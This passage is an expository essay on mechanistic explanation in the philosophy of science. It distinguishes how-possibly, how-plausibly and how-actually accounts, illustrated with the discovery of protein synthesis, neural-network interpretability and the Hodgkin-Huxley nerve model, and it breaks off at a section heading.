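# Mechanistic explanation: how-possibly, how-plausibly and how-actually accounts, and the tests that separate them

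## What a mechanism is, and how an explanation describes one

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, what each part does, and how the parts are arranged in space and time so that together they produce the system's behaviour. Biologists use such explanations to show how DNA is copied, and neuroscientists use them to show how a signal passes from one nerve cell to the next. In the past decade, some computer scientists have begun to explain trained artificial neural networks in the same way.

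Philosophers gave the idea its present form in the 1990s and 2000s. For much of the twentieth century, the leading account of scientific explanation was the covering-law model, in which explaining an event means deducing it from a law of nature and the facts of the case. Critics pointed to deductions that explain nothing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, anyone can calculate how tall a flagpole is from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but the shadow is not the reason the pole is that tall. The "new mechanists", many of whom came out of Chicago or Pittsburgh, started instead from cases in the history of biology and found that the explanations scientists accepted there were usually descriptions of mechanisms.

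Such a description can make a behaviour easy to understand and still be wrong about the system that shows it. Carl Craver, Lindley Darden and others therefore distinguish accounts of how a mechanism could work, how it plausibly works and how it actually works. Much of the debate is about what evidence justifies moving from one kind of account to the next.

### Entities, activities and organisation

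Much of the later work starts from the definition proposed in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), that mechanisms are "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting or set-up condition to a finishing or termination condition. Entities are things such as molecules and membranes, and activities are what they do, such as binding, diffusing, opening and repelling.

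Their main example is chemical transmission at a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. When an electrical signal reaches the end of the first cell, that cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the narrow cleft between the cells and bind to receptors on the second cell. The binding produces an electrical signal in the second cell by depolarising it, which means making its interior less negative relative to the outside.

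The phenomenon here, the behaviour to be explained, is the passage of the signal. The parts are the two cells, the transmitter molecules and the receptors, and their activities are releasing, diffusing, binding and depolarising. Organisation is how these parts and activities fit together. The two cells must lie close enough for diffusion to bridge the gap, the transmitter must match the receptor in shape and charge, and the steps must occur in a certain order and at a certain rate. Without organisation there is only an aggregate. The mass of a sandpile is the sum of the masses of its grains, so it stays the same when two grains are swapped, whereas a mantle clock stops if two of its parts are swapped. Darden (2008) points out in *Mechanisms and Models* that a stopped clock, even an intact one, is a machine but not a mechanism, because a mechanism has to be doing something.

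According to Machamer and colleagues, a complete description of a mechanism must not only list its parts but also show how each stage gives rise to the next, without gaps. They call this unbroken sequence productive continuity. In a mechanism written as A → B → C, the arrows provide the explanation, and each one must stand for an activity that the writer can name.

Mechanisms also nest inside one another. The electrical signal that sets off transmission has its own mechanism, which depends on sodium channels, proteins that span the cell's membrane. The inside of a resting nerve cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. Each channel contains a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped stretch of protein. As the signal spreads along the membrane, it repels those charges, the corkscrew turns, and a pore opens. Hairpin-shaped stretches of the protein then move into the pore, where their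 charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow in, and the voltage rises to a peak of roughly +50 millivolts. Neurobiologists generally stop at about this level, and don't go on to the quantum mechanics of the chemical bonds unless an anomaly requires it. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out", and hold that the stopping point varies between fields and over time.

Philosophers proposed several rival definitions after 2000, and many have since settled on a less demanding one. On this "minimal" definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) sets out, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for that phenomenon. The definition drops the word "regular", so it includes mechanisms that work only once or occasionally. It also doesn't require that a mechanism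 serve a purpose, or that its parts be separable enough to alter one at a time. "Responsible for" is deliberately vague, so that it can mean either that the mechanism produces an end state or that it underlies something the system does.

Both definitions tie a mechanism to a phenomenon, so which parts belong to the mechanism depends on the phenomenon being explained. The slow manufacture of new transmitter inside the first cell is part of the mechanism that lets a synapse keep signalling all day, but not part of the mechanism that passes a single signal. People who disagree about which parts matter may therefore be trying to explain different phenomena.

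### Causes and inner workings

We can explain why a balloon expanded in two ways. What the philosopher Wesley Salmon called an etiological explanation cites what happened beforehand, such as somebody heating the balloon. A constitutive explanation describes what goes on inside it, where the gas molecules move faster on average and together press harder on the skin. In psychology, an explanation of how children come to be able to recall episodes from their lives is etiological, while an explanation of how a human brain stores an episode is constitutive.

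An etiological explanation of an artificial neural network describes the training data and the procedure that adjusted the network, while a constitutive one describes what happens between input and output once training is over. Neither replaces the other, since a company may know every text that went into a model's training and still not know how the model adds two numbers. The distinction between how-possibly and how-actually accounts applies to both kinds of explanation, but most work on neural networks concerns the constitutive kind.

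A redescription of a phenomenon can easily pass for a constitutive explanation of it. Saying that a powder has a hallucinogenic power only repeats that it causes hallucinations. Similarly, the gas law states precisely that gases expand when heated, but doesn't explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a model "phenomenal" if it describes a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and whatever modulates them, but leaves out the causal structure in between. In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver proposed a test for whether a model goes further: its variables must correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those components. Some critics took the test to require every detail of the mechanism, but Craver replies, in the encyclopedia entry he co-wrote, that it requires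 only some.

### Schemas, sketches and filler terms

Scientists rarely write down a mechanism in full, and usually do not want to. They more often write a mechanism schema, an abstract description that they can fill in with known parts and activities. The standard example is DNA → RNA → protein, the "central dogma" of molecular biology. The arrows stand for transcription and translation, each of which textbooks break down into dozens of steps. Given a particular DNA sequence, a biologist can work out the matching RNA and predict the order of the amino acids in the protein.

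A mechanism sketch looks much like a schema on paper, but nobody can yet fill it in. Darden divides its gaps into black and grey boxes. A black box marks a place where both the component and its function are unknown. A grey box marks a known or conjectured function whose component has not been identified. When biologists find the component and have good evidence for it, the box becomes a glass box. A schema consists only of glass boxes.

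A gap in an explanation may be hard to notice when the writer covers it with a filler term, a word that names a role without saying what fills it, instead of an empty box or a question mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "activate", "cause" and "inhibitor" among the usual filler terms, and "encode", "process" and "represent" are used in a similar way in the study of minds and networks. The sentence "the hippocampus encodes the episode" has a place and a verb, and it reads like a step in a mechanism. But if "encodes" can be replaced with "does something that makes later recall possible" and the sentence loses nothing, the verb was standing in for an activity that nobody had described.

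The same word can be honest shorthand when one person uses it and filler when another does. "Transcription" is as short as "encoding", and Machamer and colleagues treat it as a legitimate schema term because it stands for steps that biologists know. Since the wording alone doesn't show whether a word is shorthand or filler, one has to ask the person who used it to explain the steps it stands for.

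Filler terms are useful because they show where the next experiment should go. They become a problem when they stay in place so long that readers stop noticing them. For example, a box diagram of memory with arrows from "encoding" to "storage" to "retrieval" makes some progress by dividing the phenomenon into three smaller ones, but it leaves out the parts and activities that produce them.

### Completeness, detail, support and scope

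Craver originally judged how good a schema is on two scales (2007), which Weiskopf describes in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011). One scale runs from how-possibly through how-plausibly to how-actually models, and the other runs from sketches through schemas to complete models. Craver and Darden later used four dimensions in their book *In Search of Mechanisms* (2013): completeness, detail, support and scope.

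A description of a mechanism is complete to the extent that it specifies the parts and activities by which each stage leads to the next. It becomes sketchier as black boxes and filler terms replace them. In practice, whether a description counts as complete depends on its purpose, and there is no sharp line between complete and incomplete models.

Detail is how much the description includes about each step. It is easily confused with completeness, which is a different property. "DNA → RNA → protein" has almost no detail, yet a biologist can fill in what happens at every arrow. An atlas of a synapse might give the diameters of ten thousand transmitter-filled vesicles and leave out what triggers their release. Several philosophers, including Mazviita Chirimuuta and Robert Batterman, have accused mechanists of assuming that more detail makes an explanation better. The encyclopedia entry replies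 that no new mechanist has claimed this, though some new mechanists grant that laboratories too often pile up irrelevant microscopic data in the name of mechanism.

Scope is the range of cases a schema fits. The central dogma holds for most protein synthesis in most species on Earth. The right schema for retroviruses, RNA → DNA → RNA → protein, is just as abstract but covers far fewer cases. Leaving out detail therefore does not by itself make a schema general. An account of one circuit in one network has very narrow scope until somebody finds the same circuit elsewhere.

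Support is the weight of evidence that the schema is true of the system. Its three grades, from weakest to strongest, are how-possibly, how-plausibly and how-actually.

People often confuse how complete an explanation is with how well the evidence supports it. Someone once explained nerve conduction by vibrations inside the nerve. A push at one end sets off a vibration, which travels to the other end. That account has no gaps, but it is false. Conversely, a physiologist who had never identified a neurotransmitter could have written that the first cell releases some substance, which somehow excites the second cell. That account has two grey boxes, because it gives the substance and the excitation their roles without identifying what fills either, but it is true of chemical synapses.

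An account of a mechanism can have no gaps and still lack evidence, partly because of how scientists fill the gaps. *Craver on mechanisms methodology* (2014) reproduces a passage in which Craver and Darden describe researchers who cobble together modules to build a how-possibly mechanism, aiming to leave no gaps. The modules are made up of entities and activities the field already knows, so a researcher who remembers enough of them can fill every gap without making new observations. The finished account reflects what the field knows about mechanisms in general and may not draw on any observation of the mechanism it describes.

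Darden's coloured boxes slightly blur the distinction between how fully a component is described and how well it is supported. A grey box becomes a glass box only when there is good evidence for the component, so her scale has no place for a component that is specific and continuous with its neighbours but unsupported. Many proposed explanations of neural networks are like this, which is a reason to keep the two scales separate.

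Philosophers disagree about whether a false account with no gaps explains anything. Machamer and colleagues accept that the vibration story makes conduction intelligible, because it connects the starting point to the end point through activities that people understand, and intelligibility does not depend on truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this only apparent explaining. On either view, the feeling of having understood is not evidence that an account is true, since the vibration story produces that feeling as readily as the sodium channel account does.

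### Trained networks as mechanisms

Whether any of this applies to artificial neural networks depends on what parts they have. Most of the networks behind current chatbots are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises these lists in a sequence of stages called layers. Within a layer, attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it. It then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the token's list. The layer's neurons work on one position at a time. A neuron here is a small calculation that takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a simple fixed function to the result.

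A neuron's activation is the value it outputs for a given input, and researchers also use the word for values inside other parts of the network. Activations change with the input, but the weights in the sums, also called parameters, stay fixed once training has set them. After its last layer, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If one token's logit rises by 1 relative to another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7.

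Engineers specify all of these parts in advance, but not features or circuits, so naming a feature or circuit means proposing a hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network is claimed to represent internally, such as a passage being in Hebrew or an image containing a curve. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that is claimed to carry out a given behaviour.

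*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) starts from this gap between design and outcome. Programmers choose things such as the number of layers, the connections and the learning algorithm, but the organisation that produces the trained network's behaviour arises unplanned during training. Once a system is complex enough, Kästner and Crook argue, researchers do better to study it as a biologist studies an organism than to treat it as an artefact whose blueprint explains it. They contrast this approach with the usual tools of explainable AI, which might show which parts of an image mattered for one classification but do not explain how the network gets from images to labels in general. Testing does not explain this either, because there are too many possible inputs to try.

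CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text, illustrates the benefit of knowing a mechanism. In 2021 researchers found that CLIP identified an apple with a paper label reading "phone" as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. The researchers found neurons in the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

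Kästner and Crook's longest example is work from 2020 and 2021 by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's group traced a circuit for detecting curves through five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Simple edge filters feed units that respond to short lines, and these feed units that respond to curves. The group then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this description, and its responses were much like the original's. Kästner and Crook treat this as a proof of principle, which seems suitably modest because the work covers one visual skill in the early layers of one network.

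Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the 2000 definition more literally to image classifiers. The entities include neurons, filters and layers, and the activities are the arithmetical operations they perform. The loaded parameters and the input image form the set-up, and the softmax probabilities are the termination condition. Rabiza also addresses the objection that a network is a mathematical object that computers simulate by multiplying matrices, so a full mechanistic explanation would have to include chips and voltages. Rabiza responds by classifying explanations of networks as mechanism sketches that deliberately leave out physical structure.

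"Sketch" is an odd word for an explanation that leaves out how a chip multiplies, because a sketch in the original sense has gaps nobody can yet fill, and engineers know how chips multiply. The idea of bottoming out justifies the omission more simply. Neurobiologists don't have to explain quantum mechanics, and by the same reasoning people who study networks can stop at addition and multiplication, unless they are asking about something that depends on the hardware, such as speed.

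These systems are far easier to study than a brain in one respect. A researcher can read every activation and parameter exactly, change any of them, and run the same input again with everything else held fixed, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But the obvious parts of a network are often less informative than those of a brain or a cell. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which makes its role in the whole hard to state. Rabiza describes a 2023 study in which researchers at Anthropic recast the activity of one layer of 512 neurons in a small language model as more than 4,000 features, each a particular combination of neuron activations. The features included DNA sequences, legal language and nutrition statements. A human judge, who did not know which was which, found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

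Full access to a network is therefore not enough to explain how it produces a particular behaviour. A complete and accurate printout of its parameters would not show which of the billions of numbers matter to that behaviour or how they group together. Researchers have to propose both the parts and what they do, and they can be wrong about either.

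## The three grades of support, and the case of protein synthesis

The term "how-possibly" comes from an argument about how historians explain events. According to *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, an essay on the dispute, Carl Hempel set out the covering-law model in 1942, under which historians too would have to deduce events from general laws. William Dray replied in *Explaining Why and Explaining How* (1957) that historians often give satisfactory explanations without such deductions.

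Dray's main example is a baseball game. A radio announcer in Victoria, British Columbia, said that a long fly ball was going to hit high on the centre-field fence, then said that the fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high couldn't work out how he had done it. Spectators could have told them that the fielder had run up the ladder of a scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field.

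The listeners were puzzled because they knew that nobody can jump twenty feet, which seemed to rule out what they had just heard from a reliable source. The ladder removes the conflict. They were not asking about the fielder's motives, and a law about how often fielders catch fly balls would not have helped them. According to Dray, explaining why something happened means showing that it had to happen, whereas explaining how it could have happened only means showing that there was no good reason to think it impossible. He called these "why-necessarily" and "how-possibly" explanations, and held that they are logically independent because they answer different questions.

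Dray argued that people would call the fact about the ladder an explanation, even though one might object that the listeners were only missing a fact and nothing needed explaining. A listener who had learned about the ladder could try the puzzle on a friend and then give him "the explanation", and the friend could be satisfied without knowing anything about the fielder's motives. Dray found the same pattern in history books. The influential Earl of Strafford opposed dissolving the Short Parliament in 1640, yet the Privy Council decided to dissolve it. The explanation is that Strafford arrived late to the meeting.

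Dray's "possibly" describes the listeners' question, not the strength of the evidence for the answer. His explanations are not conjectures, since the fielder did climb the ladder. In *Adaptation and Environment* (1990), the philosopher of biology Robert Brandon instead called an evolutionary explanation how-possibly when some of the conditions it relies on are speculative. As biologists gather evidence for those conditions, the explanation moves along a continuum until it counts as how-actually. The mechanists' usage is much closer to Brandon's than to Dray's.

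### Defining the grades

Machamer and colleagues name the three grades but don't define them. Craver defines them in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006). A how-possibly model is a loosely constrained conjecture about how parts and activities might be organised to produce the phenomenon. Its proposer may have no idea whether the parts exist, or whether they could do what the model requires. A how-plausibly model is more or less consistent with what is known about the components, their activities and their organisation. A how-actually model describes the components, activities and organisation that actually produce the phenomenon.

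Some models are how-possibly by design. A programmer can simulate part of the visual system in the programming language LISP without supposing that the brain carries out LISP's basic operations. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply, because sliding one along the other adds the logarithms of two numbers, which gives the logarithm of their product. The answers are correct, but as Craver points out, most humans don't multiply that way.

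Plausibility is harder to judge. In the 1980s the connectionists, who built small artificial neural networks as models of the mind, argued that their models were more biologically plausible than older programs because the nodes were roughly like nerve cells and changes in connection strength were roughly like changes at synapses. Later debate showed that the models were highly idealised and very different from real nerve cells. A model may satisfy the constraints its author had in mind but fail others, which is one reason to think of how-plausibly models as covering a range, as Craver does.

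A how-actually description doesn't have to be perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers the term "how-actually-enough", because how accurate a model must be depends on its use. A textbook may describe the opening of a sodium channel in numbered steps, although the process is continuous. That is close enough for most readers, but it might not be for somebody who wants to know how fast the channel opens.

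### How biologists worked out protein synthesis

The history of protein synthesis includes accounts of every grade, some of which changed grade within a few years. Cells build proteins from twenty kinds of amino acid, and each protein is a chain of them in its own specific order. A mechanism for making a protein must both supply the energy to bond the amino acids together and put them in the right order. In 1949 Frederick Sanger presented evidence that the order has no simple repeats, so repeating a short cycle of steps could not produce it.

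Biochemists began with the energy that protein synthesis requires. Paul Zamecnik and his colleagues centrifuged rat livers to separate their components, then looked for a combination that would build radioactive amino acids into chains in a test tube. Zamecnik's 1953 diagram starts with the formation of ATP, which supplies the energy, then shows the amino acids being activated and finally joined into a chain at the microsomes. Biologists later identified these particles as ribosomes with other cellular material attached.

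The diagram was a mechanism sketch. Nothing in it puts the amino acids in order, and it includes no nucleic acid, although biochemists knew that the microsomes contained RNA. The omission of nucleic acid wasn't an oversight, since Zamecnik recalled in a 1999 letter that his group had known since 1944 that they would need a role for DNA.

*Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms* (Darden 2002) describes ways of reasoning that could have led biologists to each part of the answer. One is to borrow a schema that already works for similar cases. Biochemists had a schema for reactions that need energy, in which starting materials, energy and enzymes yield a high-energy intermediate, which then turns into the product. This schema suits the bonding of amino acids, but it has no place for a molecule that sets their order and is neither a starting material nor a product. If biochemists were working from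 it, that would help explain why the 1953 diagram has no ordering step.

Another strategy, backward chaining, is to reason from a later stage of a mechanism to what must come before it. Strong covalent bonds hold a finished protein together, and forming them takes energy, so an energy-rich form of the amino acids should exist just before the chain forms. Zamecnik and Mahlon Hoagland isolated such an intermediate and found, to their surprise, that it was associated with RNA.

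Darden calls these strategies "compiled hindsight", meaning advice drawn from past cases for people working on new ones. She does not claim that the scientists consciously followed the strategies. The historical record therefore can't show that following the advice speeds up discovery, though it does show that the advice fits the problem.

Molecular biologists worked from the other end. In 1952 James Watson sketched a mechanism that began with DNA, passed through an unknown stage in which RNA carried the pattern of bases out to the cytoplasm, and ended with a protein. After Watson and Francis Crick proposed the double helix in 1953, biologists could chain forward from its structure. Weak charges on the bases hold them together in matching pairs. If the helix opened, new bases could line up along each half to form two identical helices. That accounted for how DNA is copied, but it left open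 how a row of bases could line up amino acids, which are chemically quite different.

The physicist George Gamow suggested in 1954 that proteins form directly on DNA, with amino acids fitting into "holes" in the double helix. Watson knew of biochemical evidence that proteins form in association with RNA and not on DNA, so he moved the holes to the RNA. In his version, the bases around each hole give it a shape, and different amino acids fit different shapes. The order of the bases therefore determines the order of the holes, which determines the order of the amino acids. Neighbouring amino acids then bond to form the chain.

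Machamer and colleagues call this account plausible because it named parts and activities that could produce an ordered chain, and because it was consistent with the evidence that RNA was involved. It also supplied the step that Zamecnik's diagram lacked. But the evidence gave very little support to the holes themselves, because the presence of RNA where proteins form would fit any account in which RNA does the ordering, with or without holes.

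### The failed step and its repair

In 1958 Andrei Belozersky and Alexander Spirin published a comparison of DNA and RNA in different species. The proportions of the bases in DNA differed greatly from one species to another, but those in RNA, most of which is in the ribosomes, were very similar. If ribosomes are much the same in every species, their holes are unlikely to differ enough to produce such different proteins.

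Machamer and colleagues say that this evidence disproved the holes, which slightly overstates the case. Belozersky and Spirin compared the proportions of the four bases, and two molecules with the same proportions can have the bases in different orders. The finding bears more directly on the earlier step from DNA to RNA. If ribosomal RNA were a copy of the DNA, its proportions should vary when those of the DNA do, so Darden locates the problem in that step.

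In her account, scientists revising a failed step first make sure that the anomaly isn't an experimental error. They then decide how widely it applies. When certain combinations of genes killed embryos and so produced odd ratios among the offspring, geneticists could leave their account of normal inheritance unchanged. Retroviruses required an extra step, but only in their own schema. The mismatch between DNA and ribosomal RNA affected the ordinary case, so biologists had to find and redesign the faulty part of the standard schema.

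In 1959 Crick went through the step from DNA to RNA component by component, listing how-possibly alternatives that would preserve the ribosome as the template for proteins. The list was systematic, but it left out the correct answer, a then undiscovered kind of RNA with a base composition like that of DNA. Ruling out all but one of the alternatives on the list would have made the remaining one look very well supported even though it was wrong.

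The missing molecule was messenger RNA. Tracer experiments, in which researchers label a substance and follow it through the cell, soon provided direct evidence for it. The schema already required a template between DNA and protein, but a different molecule now filled that role.

Crick had already worked out how the template could order amino acids without holes. He started from an activity, hydrogen bonding, the weak attraction that pairs nucleic acid bases in the double helix. If an amino acid were attached to an adaptor with bases of its own, those bases could pair with the template's and hold the amino acid in place. Crick circulated the idea privately in 1955 and published it in 1958. The adaptors turned out to be transfer RNAs, which the biochemists had come upon while looking for their energy-rich intermediate.

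In the mechanism that emerged, messenger RNA carries a copy of the DNA's base order to a ribosome. Transfer RNAs bring the amino acids there and pair their own bases with matching bases on the messenger. The ribosome holds the amino acids in position while they bond. It does the same job whichever protein the cell is making, which is why ribosomal RNA can be so similar in species with very different DNA.

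Zamecnik later compared the two groups to teams building a transcontinental railway from opposite ends. Zamecnik had been right about the energy and the place, and Watson about the order of the stages (DNA, then RNA, then protein). But Watson was wrong about the activity, which he took to be the fitting of shapes into holes. The 1954 account was therefore true at one level of detail and false at the next. Grading the stages and the holes separately would have been more useful than giving the whole account a single grade, which would have been misleading.

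By about 1970, biologists could use DNA → RNA → protein as a module in other mechanisms. Darden calls this strategy of putting together known parts "modular subassembly". Reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, was discovered in 1970 and became another module. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues used the enzyme in a possible explanation of why bacteria seemed to produce more of the mutations that would help them in their current surroundings. They proposed that a bacterium makes variant RNAs, monitors which of them work, and copies the successful one back into its DNA. Nobody worked out how the monitoring could happen, and the enzyme turned out to have no role in producing the mutations.

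Borrowing can also give an answer that is right but incomplete. Biologists knew that a repressor, a protein that sits on the DNA, switches off the bacterial genes for digesting lactose and falls off when lactose is present. Darden shows how one could adapt this schema to the genes for making the amino acid tryptophan, which a bacterium needs only when tryptophan is scarce. The repressor should then attach to the DNA only when tryptophan is bound to the repressor. It does, but researchers also found experimental anomalies that the borrowed schema could not explain. They had to add a second mechanism, attenuation, which fine-tunes the amount of enzyme and has no counterpart in the lactose case.

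### Whether the grades measure truth or evidence

Craver's definitions use two different standards. An account is how-possibly or how-plausibly depending on how it fits with what people know at the time, but it is how-actually only if it describes how the system really works. Because new evidence can make an account plausible but can't make it true, the three grades don't form a single scale.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a how-possibly model is a hypothesis about how the mechanism works. It may be true or false, and a true one is also a how-actually model, whether or not anybody knows it. Craver and Darden's 2013 book instead treats the grades as degrees of support. A false account with excellent evidence is how-actually if the grades measure support, at least until the evidence changes, but it was never how-actually if the term means "true enough".

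Separating truth from support gives four cases, and the search for the mechanism of protein synthesis provides an example of each.

| | True, or true enough | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported at the time** | Messenger RNA as the template, after the tracer experiments | Holes in RNA, in 1954 (though the support was thin) |
| **Unsupported at the time** | Crick's adaptors, when he first suggested them in 1955 | Gamow's holes in the DNA itself |

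In 1955 a biologist could have judged how well an account was supported (its row) but not whether it was true (its column). Crick's adaptors were a how-possibly account that happened to be true. Crick had a good chemical reason for proposing them, but Watson also had one for proposing the holes, and nobody had yet isolated an adaptor. The tracer experiments moved the messenger account from the bottom row to the top, while Watson's holes moved down in 1958. Neither account changed column, because the way cells make proteins had not changed.

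Unlike the truth of an account, its grade of support can therefore change over time, so the grade needs a date. It seems best to treat "how-actually" as a claim that an account is accurate enough for the purpose and that the evidence is good enough to say so. Like most scientific claims, this one can turn out to be wrong, but if the term required certainty, nobody could ever use it.

Some philosophers deny that there is a fact of the matter about how a mechanism works, because people choose which phenomenon to explain and that choice affects which parts count. According to the encyclopedia, many mechanists accept the role of choice but hold that, once people have chosen a phenomenon, what contributes to it doesn't depend on them. For example, biologists chose to ask how cells order amino acids, but their choice didn't determine whether amino acids are ordered by fitting into holes.

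### What how-possibly explanations are for

Craver thinks how-possibly models are useful for laying out the space of possible mechanisms, but "they are not adequate explanations". Several philosophers reply that this view treats every how-possibly explanation as an unfinished how-actually one, when some how-possibly explanations have already done what they were meant to do.

*Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* (2011) distinguishes three kinds of how-possibly explanation. The first, Dray's, shows that a phenomenon is compatible with what people already believed, despite appearances, as in the ladder example. The second offers a potential explanation, often one of several candidates, and leaves aside whether it is true, as Crick did in 1959. The third is a partial explanation, which aims to establish that a mechanism could produce the phenomenon, and did, without giving all the details.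 Zamecnik's diagram is close to this kind. The paper argues that all three have a place in science. Only the second kind clearly needs more evidence before it explains anything. Partial explanations mainly need more detail, and the ladder explanation needs neither.

Patrick Forber's *Confirmation and explaining how possible* (2010) makes a similar point about evolutionary biology. Some models show how a trait could evolve in an idealised population. Evidence about a particular species of bird would not turn such a model into a how-actually explanation, because the model is not about that species. Other how-possibly explanations describe how a particular population could have evolved, given what biologists know about it. In a comment on Forber, Thomas Reydon (2012) uses the phrase "genuine explanations and helpful heuristics", and the label "how-possibly explanation" does seem to have covered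 both.

Alisa Bokulich, in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* (2014), objects to the idea that explanations follow a single path from how-possibly to how-actually. Tiger bush is vegetation that grows in stripes in some dry regions. Scientists may have a good general account of how such patterns form but not know which specific processes produce them in a given place. The general account could then be how-actually while its more detailed versions are only how-possibly, so adding detail can lower an account's standing. Something like this happened in 1954, when Watson had the stages of protein synthesis right but was wrong about how the RNA ordered the amino acids.

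For Philippe Verreault-Julien (2019), a how-possibly explanation is a distinct claim that one thing could happen because of another. The claim can be true even if the thing happens for some other reason, but it still needs evidence, of a different kind from the evidence for a how-actually explanation. Watson's account was possible as far as anyone knew in 1954. But whether RNA could form holes of the right shapes for twenty amino acids depends on chemistry. If it couldn't, Watson had not shown how proteins could possibly form, even though his account was a reasonable conjecture.

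Lindsay Brainard, in *How to Explain How-Possibly* (2020), adds that showing that something is possible does not explain how it is possible. A photograph of the ball in the fielder's glove, twenty feet up, would prove that the catch was possible, but the listeners would be as puzzled as before.

Mechanists can accept most of this and still defend the scale. If a researcher asks how cells order amino acids, an account of how they might do it is a hypothesis about the answer, and others can fairly ask whether it is true. Craver also gives a practical reason to care, which he takes from the philosopher James Woodward. A better explanation lets people say what would happen if things were different, and so control the system. Suppose a biologist supplied one species' messenger RNA to another species' ribosomes. If the holes in a ribosome's own RNA set the order of the amino acids, the ribosomes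 would go on making their usual proteins. On the messenger account, they would make whatever proteins the new messenger specified. A biologist who wanted to change the protein would therefore need the right account, though either might satisfy one who only wanted to see how an ordered chain could form.

The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests, because they are mostly discussing answers to different questions. The logarithmic scales completely explain how an object whose only moving parts are two sticks could multiply, and no further evidence will improve that explanation. As an account of how a child multiplies, the same mechanism is only a conjecture, and in this case a false one.

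## Evidence from fit: the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse

Scientists often judge a proposed mechanism by its fit, which is how closely the behaviour they calculate from it matches the behaviour they observe. A bad fit usually means that something in the account is wrong or missing. A good fit is harder to interpret, because two systems can give the same answers without working alike, as the marked sticks and a child do when they multiply. Philosophers of neuroscience have argued about what a good fit shows, largely by discussing a model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952.

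### The nerve impulse and the voltage clamp

A nerve impulse, or action potential, is a brief spike in the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. When a stimulus depolarises the membrane past a threshold, sodium ions flow in and drive the voltage up, then potassium ions flow out and bring it back down. For a short time afterwards, called the refractory period, a second stimulus produces a smaller spike or none.

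Hodgkin and Huxley worked on the squid giant axon, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre across, thick enough to hold an electrode lengthwise inside it. Huxley (2002), in *From overshoot to voltage clamp*, recalls that in 1939 they found that the inside of the fibre becomes electrically positive during the spike. They began their voltage-clamp experiments in 1948.

The spike is hard to analyse directly because of feedback. Voltage changes the membrane's conductance, which is how readily it lets ions carry current across, and this changes the current, which in turn changes the voltage. A voltage clamp breaks this loop by suddenly moving the membrane to a new voltage and holding it there with an electronic circuit. The current the circuit supplies to hold the voltage shows how much current the ions are carrying at each moment. Hodgkin and Huxley also recorded in sea water with choline in place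 of sodium, which helped them separate the sodium current from the potassium current.

### The current equation

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, treated a patch of membrane as an electrical circuit with four branches side by side. The total current I is the sum of the currents in the branches:

I = C·dV/dt + gK·n⁴·(V − VK) + gNa·m³h·(V − VNa) + gL·(V − VL)

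V is the difference between the membrane's voltage and its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor. C is the membrane's capacitance and dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes, so this term is zero under a voltage clamp.

The potassium term applies Ohm's law, in which current equals conductance times driving force. The driving force, V − VK, is the difference between the present voltage and the voltage at which there is no net flow of potassium. The membrane's maximum potassium conductance is gK, and n⁴ is the fraction available at a given moment. The sodium term has the same form, with m³h as the available fraction. The last term covers a small leak of other ions, mainly chloride, whose conductance is constant.

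All the changes in conductance therefore come from n, m and h, which have no units and range from 0 to 1. Each follows an equation of the same kind. For n it is

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α and β are rates that depend only on the voltage. One can picture n as the proportion of some particles that are in a position to let potassium through. The particles outside that position move into it at the rate α, and those already there leave at the rate β. If the experimenter holds the voltage fixed, n approaches α/(α + β), quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

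Hodgkin and Huxley raised n to the fourth power because potassium conductance rises after a delay but falls without one. If n starts at 0 and rises towards 1, n⁴ is only about 0.02 when n reaches 0.39. If n instead starts at 1 and falls towards 0 at the same rate, then after the same interval n is 0.61 and n⁴ is already down to 0.14. In terms of the particles, potassium can pass only where four of them are in place at once, so all four must arrive before it can pass, and it is blocked as soon as any one leaves.

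The fourth power also makes the conductance very sensitive to n. In one axon, Hodgkin and Huxley estimated n at 0.315 at rest and 0.772 once the fibre had settled at a depolarisation of 32 millivolts. The full model has a maximum potassium conductance of 36 millisiemens (mS) per square centimetre. Raising n from 0.32 to 0.77, slightly more than double, therefore increases the conductance more than thirtyfold, from about 0.38 mS per square centimetre (36 × 0.32⁴) to about 12.7 (36 × 0.77⁴).

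The model uses two variables for sodium because sodium conductance rises and then falls even while the clamp holds the voltage steady. Physiologists call this fall inactivation. Depolarisation raises m quickly and lowers h slowly, so m³h is large only briefly. In the particle picture, sodium can pass where three activating particles are in place and a fourth, blocking particle is absent.

### What the model reproduced

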